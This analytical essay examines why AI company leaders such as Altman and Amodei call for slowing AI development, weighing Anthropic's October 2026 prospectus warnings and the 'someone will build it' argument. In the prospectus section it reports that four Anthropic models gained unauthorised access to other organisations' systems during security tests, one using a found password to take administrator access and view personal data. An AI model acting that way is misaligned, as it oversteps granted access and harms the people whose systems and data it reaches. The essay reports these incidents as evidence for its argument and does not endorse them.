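Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told OpenAI's staff at a meeting that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) places the meeting a few days after Coxon's resignation. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) links it to growing concern about models that had escaped human control.

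*Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman posted on 12 September that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Altman also said that the shift towards safety would have a cost. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he justified the cost as a way to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly. A company can want public confidence whether or not it fears extinction, so his reason doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test will be whether OpenAI or Anthropic delays a valuable model when its competitors do not.

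### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 looks very different from talk that carries no penalty for being false. American law lets investors sue if such a filing contains a false statement about something important, or misleadingly leaves something out. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

But the law mostly punishes companies for warning too little. Shareholders may have a case if Anthropic omits a danger that later materialises, while few people will complain if it describes one that never does. A clear warning also makes it harder for shareholders to argue that nobody told them. A company's lawyers might therefore include extinction among the risks even if its leaders thought the chance was tiny.

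Long lists of risks are also normal, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's was unusually long, at 69,800 words compared with Meta's 15,600, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But much of Anthropic's list covers ordinary problems, such as paying for more computing power than customers turn out to need.

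Mills writes that no company in modern history had gone to such "existential extremes" in a filing like this, which makes the warning slightly better evidence of sincerity than standard legal text would be. Nolan reports that Anthropic also acknowledged two things few advertisers would tell customers: that concern about catastrophe exists "within our organization", and that no insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

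The specific disclosures are more useful than the general warning about humanity. Anthropic reported that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also admitted that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

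A company can get into legal trouble by describing something as merely possible when it has already happened, so Anthropic had good reason to report these incidents whatever its leaders felt about them. The incidents are still good evidence that the leaders' concern has some basis in what their models do.

### "Someone will build it, so it should be us"

If the leaders are afraid, people naturally ask why they are building the technology. Their usual answer has three steps:

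1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. The danger depends on who builds it and how.
3. We would be more careful than the others, so we should be among the builders.

Altman was already reasoning like this in 2015, when he told Musk that someone other than Google should get there first. Amodei gives a fuller version. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice, attracts staff and customers with it, and so pushes its competitors to copy it. He doesn't claim that Anthropic must finish first. He tells new recruits to let the companies they rejected know which practice made them choose Anthropic. Within hours of Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, Altman made the same promise, which is a good example of a competitor copying a practice.

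Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which is the main difficulty. Suppose the chance of extinction would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its safety practices lower this by 4 percentage points as others copy them. If the extra competition adds 2 points, the total falls to 18% and Anthropic has helped, but if it adds 6, the total rises to 22%. With 8 billion people alive, a 2-point change in either direction means 160 million more or fewer expected deaths. Nobody can measure either effect accurately, and the people making the estimate own shares in the company.

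Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful building will turn out well. Amodei does explain how good practices might spread, but he gives much less reason to think they will spread faster than the danger grows.

The claim that someone will build advanced AI also becomes more likely to be true as more people act on it. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they were worried about Google, and people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic and xAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about.

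The philosophers whom leaders cite support parts of the argument. Bostrom agreed that much depends on how people build superintelligence, and he has never asked for a permanent ban. But "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely. A very careful newcomer might still reduce the danger by winning, but the model does not generally support starting another company.

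Longtermism gives a reason to be patient. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord also thinks humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what to do. These arguments would support a company joining the race only if that lowered the total risk. Joy, whom Amodei credits most warmly, wanted people to give up dangerous lines of research altogether.

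Yudkowsky's institute initially planned to build a friendly superintelligence before somebody built a hostile one. AI companies now describe themselves in similar terms, but Yudkowsky has since abandoned the plan.

Effective altruism offers the closest support. In "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014), MacAskill argued that a person can sometimes do more good by taking a morally controversial job and donating the salary, partly because someone else would otherwise have done the same work. But his argument works best for someone who fills an existing vacancy. If one banker turns down a job, the bank hires another. The founders of an AI company add a new competitor, so they can't assume the same work would have happened without them.

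Amodei's call for a slowdown also weakens the first step of the argument. If companies and governments can agree to build AI more slowly, they have some control over its arrival, and a company can no longer justify its own speed just by saying that everyone else is moving fast.
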